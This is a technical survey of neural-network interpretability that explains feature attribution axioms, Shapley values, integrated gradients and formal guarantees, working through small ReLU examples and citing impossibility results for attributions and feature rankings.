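# From Feature Attribution Axioms to Formal Guarantees for Explanations of Whole Neural Networks

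## Local explanations, global explanations and kinds of guarantee

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Some methods explain a single output, such as a bank model's refusal of one loan, and others try to explain the whole model. Several methods for single outputs come with mathematical proofs that their explanations have certain properties, while methods for whole models mostly do not. Whether whole-model methods could have guarantees depends a lot on what "guarantee" means, because the word covers quite different things.

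### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each class. The network computes the outputs from the inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

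A whole layer computes ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where h stands for the incoming numbers, and the next layer multiplies the result by its own weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, give the formula W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ for one of the standard blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

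A small example is the one-neuron network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes a logical AND. This description explains the entire network, and anyone can check it on the four possible inputs.

Nobody can do this by hand for a network of realistic size, because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers still do not understand the system even though they know every weight exactly and can recompute or alter any activation at will. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a field that studies formal objects with empirical methods and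 does not primarily aim to prove theorems. This approach is probably one reason proofs about whole networks are scarce.

### Explaining one output and explaining the network

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) drew an early distinction between local and global interpretability. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, which matters more for scientific understanding or detecting bias. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines "global" more strictly, requiring that a person understand the whole logic of the model and be able to follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome.

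The best-known local explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) a score for its share in one output. Many such methods measure the change in output from a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. In the AND network with baseline (0, 0), the output at (1, 1) is 1, and each feature scores ½ because the two play identical roles. At (0, 1) the output is 0, as at the baseline, and a natural attribution scores both features zero. Each set of scores is right for the input it explains, but someone who saw only the zeros might well conclude that the network ignores both features.

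*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for another kind of local explanation, called a sufficient explanation. This is a subset of the input features that, when fixed at their present values, guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take. In the AND network at (0, 1), fixing x₁ = 0 is enough, because the output then stays at 0 for every x₂ between 0 and 1.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives one definition for both local and global explanations. Let f be the network and T a simpler model offered as its explanation. Let L(T, f, A) be the error of T as an approximation of f on a region A of the input space, and Ω(T) the complexity of T. T explains f on A if both the error and the complexity are low. For a global explanation, A is the whole region relevant to the task. For a local one, A is a ball around a single input x*, the set of all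 x with d(x, x*) ≤ r for some distance d and radius r. Without the complexity term, the network would count as a perfect explanation of itself.

Under this definition, a global explanation is always relative to a chosen region of inputs. The rule "output 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0" has no error on the four binary inputs of the AND network. But if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the rule fails because at (1, 0.5) the network outputs 0.5 and the rule gives 0.

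Some authors use "global" more loosely. *Methods Overview* calls a method global if it describes a model's average behaviour across a dataset, for instance by shuffling the values of each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's error rises. The resulting ranking of features is useful for debugging, but it does not let anyone work out what the model will do on a given input, which an explanation with low L must do.

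Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. On binary inputs, the product x₁ · x₂ gives the same outputs as the AND network in all four cases, but the network never multiplies its inputs together. To show how a network works, an explanation must therefore match its intermediate steps, which a test of outputs alone can't establish.

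### Three routes to the whole network

One way to make a large network manageable is to sort its neurons into groups, study each group separately and combine the results. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated the network as a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. They measured clusterability, or how well the neurons divide into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Large image classifiers divided better than 99 out of 100 copies with shuffled weights. The measure uses only weights, so it doesn't show what any group does. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, instead grouped neurons by role, based on how their activations correlate with the inputs and outputs. Single neurons may be the wrong units to sort. Saha, Bergen and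 Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tried to disable one task in a multi-task network while sparing another. In networks with a smooth nonlinearity, switching off selected neurons scored 0.00 on their index of separation, while switching off directions in activation space that mix many neurons scored as high as 0.47.

Designers can also build the network so that there is less to decode. A small decision tree is readable as it stands, and they hope to keep some of that readability in a neural network. Barez and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which force the computation through a layer of concepts that people chose beforehand. These models lose accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Some later variants recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but that information is not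 readable. Other designs constrain the network's structure instead of specifying concepts, for example by forcing most weights to zero. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) warns that separate modules need not acquire meaningful roles, and makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training to encourage them to specialise.

Mechanistic interpretability usually reverse-engineers a network that has already been trained. Researchers look for circuits, subgraphs of the network's components that they claim produce a given behaviour. The evidence comes largely from interventions such as patching, in which researchers replace the activations of some components and see what changes downstream. Ideally, this work produces a mechanistic interpretation, a human-readable program claimed to describe what the internal parts compute.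 Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which have to recover the model's performance on a dataset of queries, from circuits that trace the decision on one query. A circuit for one query is a local explanation, even if it describes the network's internals in depth, and is not a step towards a global one. Even a capability circuit may capture only part of the computation behind the behaviour.

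Researchers often read circuits from a trained substitute for part of the network, because the network's own neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The substitute's units are sparsely active and easier to label. Researchers also call these units "features", but they are different from the input features used in attribution.

### What a guarantee is

A claim of low error becomes a guarantee when someone shows that L(T, f, A) ≤ ε for a specific number ε. The value of that guarantee depends on what it is about, which inputs it covers and how strongly it has been established.

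A guarantee may concern a method, one trained model, or one explanation of one model. A guarantee about a method holds for every model within the method's scope. Axioms work this way. An axiom is a property that an explanation method, or an explanation, is required to have, stated precisely enough to prove or refute. Completeness, for example, requires the attribution scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. A guarantee about one trained model could be a proof that a particular classifier reaches a certain accuracy. As an example of a guarantee about one explanation, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit agrees with an image model across a continuous region of inputs. A proved statement about one particular model or explanation is called a certificate.

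Guarantees also differ in the property they cover. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that a circuit stays the same under a bounded number of edits to the dataset used to discover it. This guarantees stability, but even a perfectly stable circuit can match the network poorly.

A guarantee can cover a single input, a region around it, a probability distribution over inputs, or every possible input. No one can check every possible input by running the network, since even greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels number about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. For regions, there are programs called verifiers that prove or refute a property over a set of inputs without checking them one at a time. A guarantee over a distribution limits how often an explanation fails but not where. If it fails on 5% of inputs, those may be the unusual cases that worry a safety auditor. A guarantee over a region holds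 for every input in that region but doesn't extend beyond it.

Guarantees differ in strength. A proof rules out exceptions within its assumptions, while a statistical bound holds with a stated confidence. For example, suppose an explanation makes no errors on 59 test inputs drawn independently from the distribution of interest. If its true error rate were above 5%, the probability of this result would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. Claiming a rate of at most 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 tests without an error. An estimate is weaker than a proof or a statistical bound because, although it may be well reasoned, it has no proved limit on how far off it is.

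The difference in strength matters in practice. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and compared the twenty most active features before and after in an interpretable substitute for parts of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. At the worst layer, the old and new sets shared 27% of their combined features after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 5% after a full paraphrase. Some of this change comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. The tests show that the overlap can fall this far, but they cannot rule out that it falls further.

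So Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to bound the smallest δ such that, everywhere in a region around an input, each number in the substitute's output lies within δ of the number it is meant to reproduce. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and the verifier gives an upper bound. These bounds are proved for one explanation of one model over a region. That region is narrower than one might wish, because the verifier cannot yet carry a set of paraphrases through the entire model. Instead, at each layer the proof covers the convex hull of the activations that the perturbed inputs produced there (the smallest convex set containing them all). In later layers both bounds rose, arguably to the point where the interpretations stop being meaningful.

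The proof that a method satisfies an axiom on every network comes from the method's formula and doesn't require examining any particular network. If the axiom is completeness, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input, for any input, any baseline and any network within the method's scope. This holds for the AND network, for a medical classifier, and for a network with random weights that does nothing useful.

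The other claim is "this explanation of this network errs on at most 5% of inputs". Suppose the explanation is a decision tree T that stands in for one bank's credit model f. The claim is then that P[T(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ 0.05 for x drawn from the distribution D of applicants. Establishing this requires running or analysing f itself, and if the bank retrains the model, the claim must be checked again.

Neither claim implies the other. Attribution scores can add up exactly without letting a person predict the model's next output, and a tree can meet the 5% bound even if its author guessed it.

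Obtaining any of these guarantees for a global explanation may mean losing some accuracy, as with the concept bottleneck, and it takes computing time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares types of model by whether it is strictly harder to compute an explanation of one output or its global counterpart. The explanation of one output is not always easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that certain global explanations with guarantees are efficient to compute even for neural networks, while their local counterparts are NP-hard, meaning that the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst cases. These global explanations identify which input features matter to the network's behaviour, but not what the neurons do with them.

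## The axioms of feature attribution and what they prove

An attribution method takes a model F, an input x with n features and a baseline x′, and returns n scores, A₁ to Aₙ. F is one output of the network, such as the score for one class. Many useless rules fit this description, including ones that ignore the model, so researchers need a way to tell good methods from bad ones.

Experiments are a poor way to evaluate attribution methods. One common test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the network's output drops. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that the output could drop only because the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data. Another test checks whether the high-scoring pixels lie inside a box that a person drew around the object. Correct scores would do badly on this test if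 the network recognised a butterfly partly by the leaf under it. When such a test gives a bad result, it is hard to know whether the fault lies with the attribution or the network. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore started from properties that a method should have on every network, an approach they took from economists' work on how to split a shared cost.

### The axioms

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline, so that A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′). This matters most when people use the output's numerical value. If a network sets insurance premiums, complete scores divide the difference between a customer's premium and the baseline premium among the items on the application form.

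Sensitivity (a) requires that if x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ is not zero. The most obvious attribution method, the gradient, violates this axiom. It assigns each feature the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. For example, the one-feature network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2. The output is flat beyond x = 1, so the derivative at 2 is zero and the only feature receives an attribution of zero.

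Sensitivity (b), also called dummy, is the converse safeguard: if F does not depend on xᵢ at all, then Aᵢ = 0.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they compute the same function. If F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G), even if their neurons and weights differ.

Linearity requires A(x, x′, αF + βG) = αA(x, x′, F) + βA(x, x′, G) for any numbers α and β. If a bank averages the outputs of two credit models, the scores for the combined model must be the average of the scores for each.

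Symmetry requires Aᵢ = Aⱼ when swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F and the two features have equal values in the input (xᵢ = xⱼ) and in the baseline (xᵢ′ = xⱼ′). Symmetry and completeness together force the scores of ½ and ½ for the AND network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1).

Sundararajan and colleagues treated sensitivity (a) as a consequence of completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this doesn't hold for attribution methods in general. For example, a rule that always attributes the entire change in output to feature 1 is complete, but it breaks sensitivity (a) when only feature 2 has changed. Completeness does imply sensitivity (a) for methods that give zero attribution to every unchanged feature.

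### The Shapley value

The oldest method with a proof of this kind comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a set N of n players should divide what they earn together. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S would earn without the others, with v(∅) = 0. Shapley required the shares to add up to v(N), players who add the same amount to every group to get equal shares, a player who adds nothing to any group to get nothing, and the shares to be linear in v. Exactly one rule satisfies all four requirements for every possible v:

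φᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If the players enter a room one by one, the formula gives each player the amount they add to the group's value on arrival, averaged over all n! orders.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches why no other rule is possible. Suppose a game has value 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable, so each gets 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of these games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes every game's shares.

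When this is applied to a network, the features are the players. One choice of v(S) is the change in output when the features in S take their input values and the rest stay at the baseline. Other choices can give different scores. An exact calculation covers 2ⁿ groups, and Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

A small network from Sundararajan and colleagues' appendix makes a good test case:

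f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The output goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). If x₁ changes first, the output rises to 2 and then falls to 1 when x₂ changes, so x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1. If x₂ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₁ changes, so x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 0. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

### Integrated gradients

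Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that needs far fewer evaluations. The gradient at the input can miss what happened on the way there, as it did with the flat network above, so their method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3t, t) for t from 0 to 1. At each point, the output of f is ReLU(3t − 1 − t) = ReLU(2t − 1), which is zero until t = ½. After that, the derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and −1 with respect to x₂. Each derivative is therefore nonzero for half the path, and the scores are 3 · ½ = 1.5 and 1 · (−½) = −0.5. They add up to 1, the change in output.

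Completeness holds in general because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). The other axioms follow more directly from the formula. For example, if F does not depend on a feature, its derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the feature's attribution is zero.

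A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. With five equally spaced points for f (t = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), three fall in the active half, and the scores are 1.8 and −0.6. They add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The theorem applies to the exact integral, so anyone who relies on it should check that the approximate scores add up to nearly the right total.

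Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on f at this input, but they can differ. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the smaller feature x₁ determines the output all along the straight line from baseline to input. Integrated gradients therefore give x₁ the full change of 1 and x₂ nothing, while the Shapley value gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other. The two methods disagree because they use different notions of symmetry. In Shapley's game, neither feature changes the output alone, so the two are interchangeable and must receive equal attributions. The symmetry axiom for attributions doesn't require this here, because the two input values differ.

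### Two networks that compute the same function

The same appendix contains a second network:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner sums of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. The two functions are therefore equal everywhere and have the same derivatives wherever these exist. Integrated gradients use no other information about the network, so the scores for g are also 1.5 and −0.5.

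DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead pass scores backwards through the network, neuron by neuron. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline. In f, the sum inside the output neuron rises by 2, from −1 to 1, with x₁ contributing 3 and x₂ contributing −1. The output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT's standard "rescale" rule halves the contributions to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the neuron that receives x₁ rises from 0 to 2, and the one that receives x₂ rises from 0 to 1. The output rises by the difference between these two increases, so the rule leaves the contributions at 2 and −1.

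LRP divides the output value of 1 among the incoming signals in proportion to their size. The basic rule that Sarpong and Commey give leaves constants out of this division, so the signals are 3 and −1 in f but 2 and −1 in g.

| Method | Scores for f at (3, 1) | Scores for g at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (rescale rule) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
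| LRP (basic rule) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

All six pairs add up to 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem. The difference arises because f subtracts the constant 1 in its output neuron, where both features share the effect, while g subtracts it in a neuron that receives only x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could produce either version depending on where it happens to start, and that an explanation of the output should not depend on this.

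### From a list of axioms to a uniqueness theorem

More than one method can satisfy the same axioms. A characterisation theorem proves that only one method satisfies every axiom in a given set, so anyone who disagrees with that method's scores must reject at least one of the axioms. Shapley's theorem has this form. The axioms listed so far do not single out integrated gradients, because the Shapley value also satisfies all of them but gives different scores for min(x₁, x₂).

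Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the uniqueness of integrated gradients in two steps, both of which had gaps. Their argument uses path methods, which replace the straight line from x′ to x with some other route γ(t) and compute ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt. For example, changing x₁ first and x₂ second gives 2 and −1 on f. The Shapley value is the average over all n! routes that change one feature at a time. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), path methods keep the axioms of integrated gradients except possibly symmetry. Citing a theorem on cost sharing by Friedman (2004), Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that among single paths, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

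Lundstrom and colleagues found the first gap. Friedman's theorem is about costs that never fall when someone demands more, and cost shares that are never negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. Without Friedman's restrictions, paths that double back become admissible. For F = x₁x₂, one such path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), then along the bottom and up the right-hand side. It moves up the right-hand side twice, raising the output by 1 each time, so x₂ scores 2. It moves left along the top once, lowering the output by 1, so x₁ scores −1. This method satisfies all four axioms. But no average of monotone paths, in which each feature moves in only one direction, could give x₁ a negative score here, because raising either feature never lowers the product.

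An additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, repairs this. It requires that no score be negative if F never falls as features move from baseline values towards input values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for continuously differentiable models, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. (Their definition of a method already includes implementation invariance.) Their proof adds to F a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to remove the added function. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths spend zero total time at kinks, the points where the derivative jumps. Their paper left open whether the original four axioms at least force a method to be an average of path methods, monotone or not.

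The uncorrected claim still appears in Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post in favour of integrated gradients. The post takes the claim from Friedman and adds an axiom about changes of coordinates to select the straight-line path. The first step of that argument isn't secure without non-decreasing positivity or a similar condition.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) found the gap in the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same input value and the same baseline value. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and take any other route elsewhere, for instance changing x₁ first at (3, 1), without violating the axiom.

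### Four characterisations that hold

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this second gap with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when someone changes the units of a feature, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. Dividing the units of x₁ by 3 turns the input (3, 1) into (1, 1), where symmetry does apply and forces the straight line. The method must therefore take the straight line at (3, 1) as well. The result is the first of their four characterisations:

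| Assumptions that single out integrated gradients | Assumption that the Shapley value fails |
|---|---|
| Monotone path method, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Using a single path |
| Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Proportionality |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| A fixed rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations | The rule for monomials |

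The first result is the least satisfying, because it assumes from the start that attribution uses a single path. The main argument for that restriction is that averaging over every order of changing the features is computationally infeasible, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them. The other three results compare integrated gradients with all baseline attribution methods.

Proportionality applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. It requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero. The AND network is such a model. At (1, 0.5) it outputs 0.5, and integrated gradients give scores of 1/3 and 1/6, in the same 2:1 ratio as the inputs. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model.

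Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − xᵢ′). If, at every point in the box between baseline and input, one model responds no more strongly to feature i than another does to feature j, then i's score per unit in the first model must not exceed j's in the second. The axiom also applies when the two models are the same, so the AND network, which responds identically to both of its features, must give them equal scores per unit. Integrated gradients satisfy this, giving 1/3 per unit for both, but the Shapley value gives 1/4 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. For ReLU networks, the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity stated without derivatives.

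The fourth characterisation starts from products of powers, such as F = (x₁ − x₁′)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x₂′). If each feature moves 2 away from its baseline, the output changes by 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value splits this change equally, but integrated gradients give x₁ a share of 100/101, because x₁ supplies 100 of the 101 factors. If a method always divides the change in such products in proportion to the exponents, and its scores for a function's Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the function itself, then it is integrated gradients. This version covers only analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

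Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best, even with four theorems in favour of integrated gradients. No cost-sharing method can have every desirable property, and attribution has impossibility theorems too.

### The logical form of the result

The completeness theorem for integrated gradients covers every model in a class, provided that the integral exists. This condition excludes a few cases, such as max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the straight line runs along a kink. A characterisation theorem states that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms across the class. Both theorems apply to any new network in the class without further proof.

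Implementation invariance means that examining that network's internals could not change its scores. At (0.5, 0), the sum inside the output neuron is −0.5 in f and 0 in g, so the two networks compute their output differently, but their attributions are identical at every input.

The scores are unique only because the axioms apply to the whole class of models. Of the axioms listed at the start, only completeness restricts the scores of f at (3, 1) without reference to another input or model, and it allows every pair (a, 1 − a). Symmetric monotonicity, applied to the two features of f itself, rules out only the pairs with a below ¾. The theorems arrive at 1.5 and −0.5 by requiring consistency with the scores of other, mostly hypothetical models.

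## What the attribution axioms leave unproved

People usually read attribution scores to find out how a model behaves, for example whether higher savings would improve an applicant's credit score. Two functions of a single feature show that the axioms don't settle such questions. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75 and fall with slope −2 after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. By completeness, the only feature receives the entire change in output, so its score is 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, a small increase in the feature raises f and lowers g.

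If x stands for savings, the attribution is the same under f and g, but the advice to save more is right under f and wrong under g. Every complete method gives these scores, so choosing a different one doesn't help. The function g is also simple enough for a network with two neurons to compute on inputs from 0 upwards, where it equals 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75).

### From the example to a theorem

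In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this can happen to every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

The theorem assumes a sufficiently rich class of models. The class must contain models that show, near the input x, each of the behaviours the user wants to tell apart, and it must leave enough freedom to adjust a model away from x until its scores match those of another. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. If F(x) = wx, dividing the score by the change in x gives w, so the score reveals the slope.

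Completeness then requires the scores to sum to the change in output, as it did for f and g. The baseline can be a single input or, as is common with SHAP, an average over many inputs.

Linearity extends the argument to models with several features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, F₁(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ), each feature should get the score of its own function. Under the previous section's definitions, this requires the dummy axiom as well as linearity. Without dummy, a rule could give feature 1 its derivative and feature 2 the rest of the change in output. That rule would be complete and linear, and would give the correct slope for feature 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy dummy, so they can't assign scores this way.

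Finally, Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores at x and must decide whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as an output that rises with feature i. The test's sensitivity (unrelated to the axioms of that name) is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" among models in the class that have the behaviour. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct "no" among those that lack it. Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

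Specificity can be at most 1 − sensitivity, which is what guessing achieves. The functions f and g show why. Let q be the probability that a user says "rising" after seeing a score of 1. Sensitivity is at most q because f is rising, and specificity is at most 1 − q because g is falling, so the two can't add up to more than 1, however the user interprets the score.

The same reasoning applies to recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve a decision, and to the search for spurious features, where an auditor wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore. The flat network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section illustrates the auditor's case. Completeness requires a score of 1 at x = 2, but if the auditor asks whether small changes in x matter there, the correct score is the gradient, which is zero.

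These results concern the worst case in the class, so knowing more about a particular network can change the conclusion. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and a continuity condition. It proves that, for smooth models, their scores differ from the gradient times the change in input by at most an amount proportional to M, the model's maximum curvature. With one feature and a move from 0 to 1, Taylor's theorem puts the score within M/2 of the slope at 1. A score of 1 therefore shows that the output is rising at 1 if M is below 2. No finite M exists for g, because it has a kink. An auditor who could prove a curvature bound for one trained network could draw conclusions from its scores that the axioms alone don't support.

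### Trained networks and direct tests

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on tabular and image data to see whether the problem arises in practice. They plotted how sensitivity and specificity trade off as the user moves the threshold for saying "yes". SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing, which produces a diagonal line on such a plot. These results matter more for practice than the theorem does, because the networks were not trained to be worst cases.

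The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It gives the slope directly, which predicts the effect of small enough changes but can fail for larger ones. For example, the slope of g at x = 0.74 is 2, but moving to x = 1 lowers the output from 1.48 to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. One more run, at 0.9, distinguishes the two functions above, since f(0.9) = 0.9 and g(0.9) = 1.2. For a model with many features, a user might ask what share of small random changes to an input raises the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, 18,445 random changes are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the model. The estimate answers only one question about one input, and that many runs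 take little compute for a credit model but a lot for a large language model.

A well-defined task can also be impossible for any attribution method. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that attributions that provide recourse cannot be robust, meaning they cannot always vary continuously with the input. Suppose a model accepts values below −1 or above 1, and applicants can change their value by at most 1.2. Someone at −0.9 has to move down and someone at 0.9 has to move up, so an attribution whose sign indicates the direction must be negative at −0.9 and positive at 0.9. If it varies continuously, it is zero somewhere in between, and an applicant there gets no direction.

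### Rankings that change with retraining

Many users care more about which features matter most overall than about the scores for one input. They often rank features by the average size of their SHAP scores across a dataset. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, or strongly correlated. A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking has no ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

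They assume that different models rank correlated features in opposite orders, which they call the Rashomon property. Suppose two thermometers in the same room give nearly identical readings x₁ and x₂, and the quantity to predict is x₁ + x₂. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ predict it about equally well, but one relies entirely on the first thermometer and the other on the second. A complete ranking has to put one thermometer above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

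That is the entire proof, and it nearly follows from the definition of "stable". The formal premise requires only two models with opposite rankings, regardless of their accuracy. Caraker and colleagues use a separate symmetry argument to show that these models can be equally good. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model exchanges their importance without changing its expected error.

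How much the result matters in practice therefore depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, using gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. This difference is partly expected, because more features make more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

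Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas, of which only 80 have proofs of five lines or more. It confirms that the impossibility follows from the Rashomon property without further assumptions. Lean can't check whether real training satisfies that property, and it doesn't check the survey.

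Some of the other results depend on assumptions that are stated in Lean without proof. For gradient boosting, these include a formula for how often the trees use each feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that the trees will use the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as its partner. In the experiments, the ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

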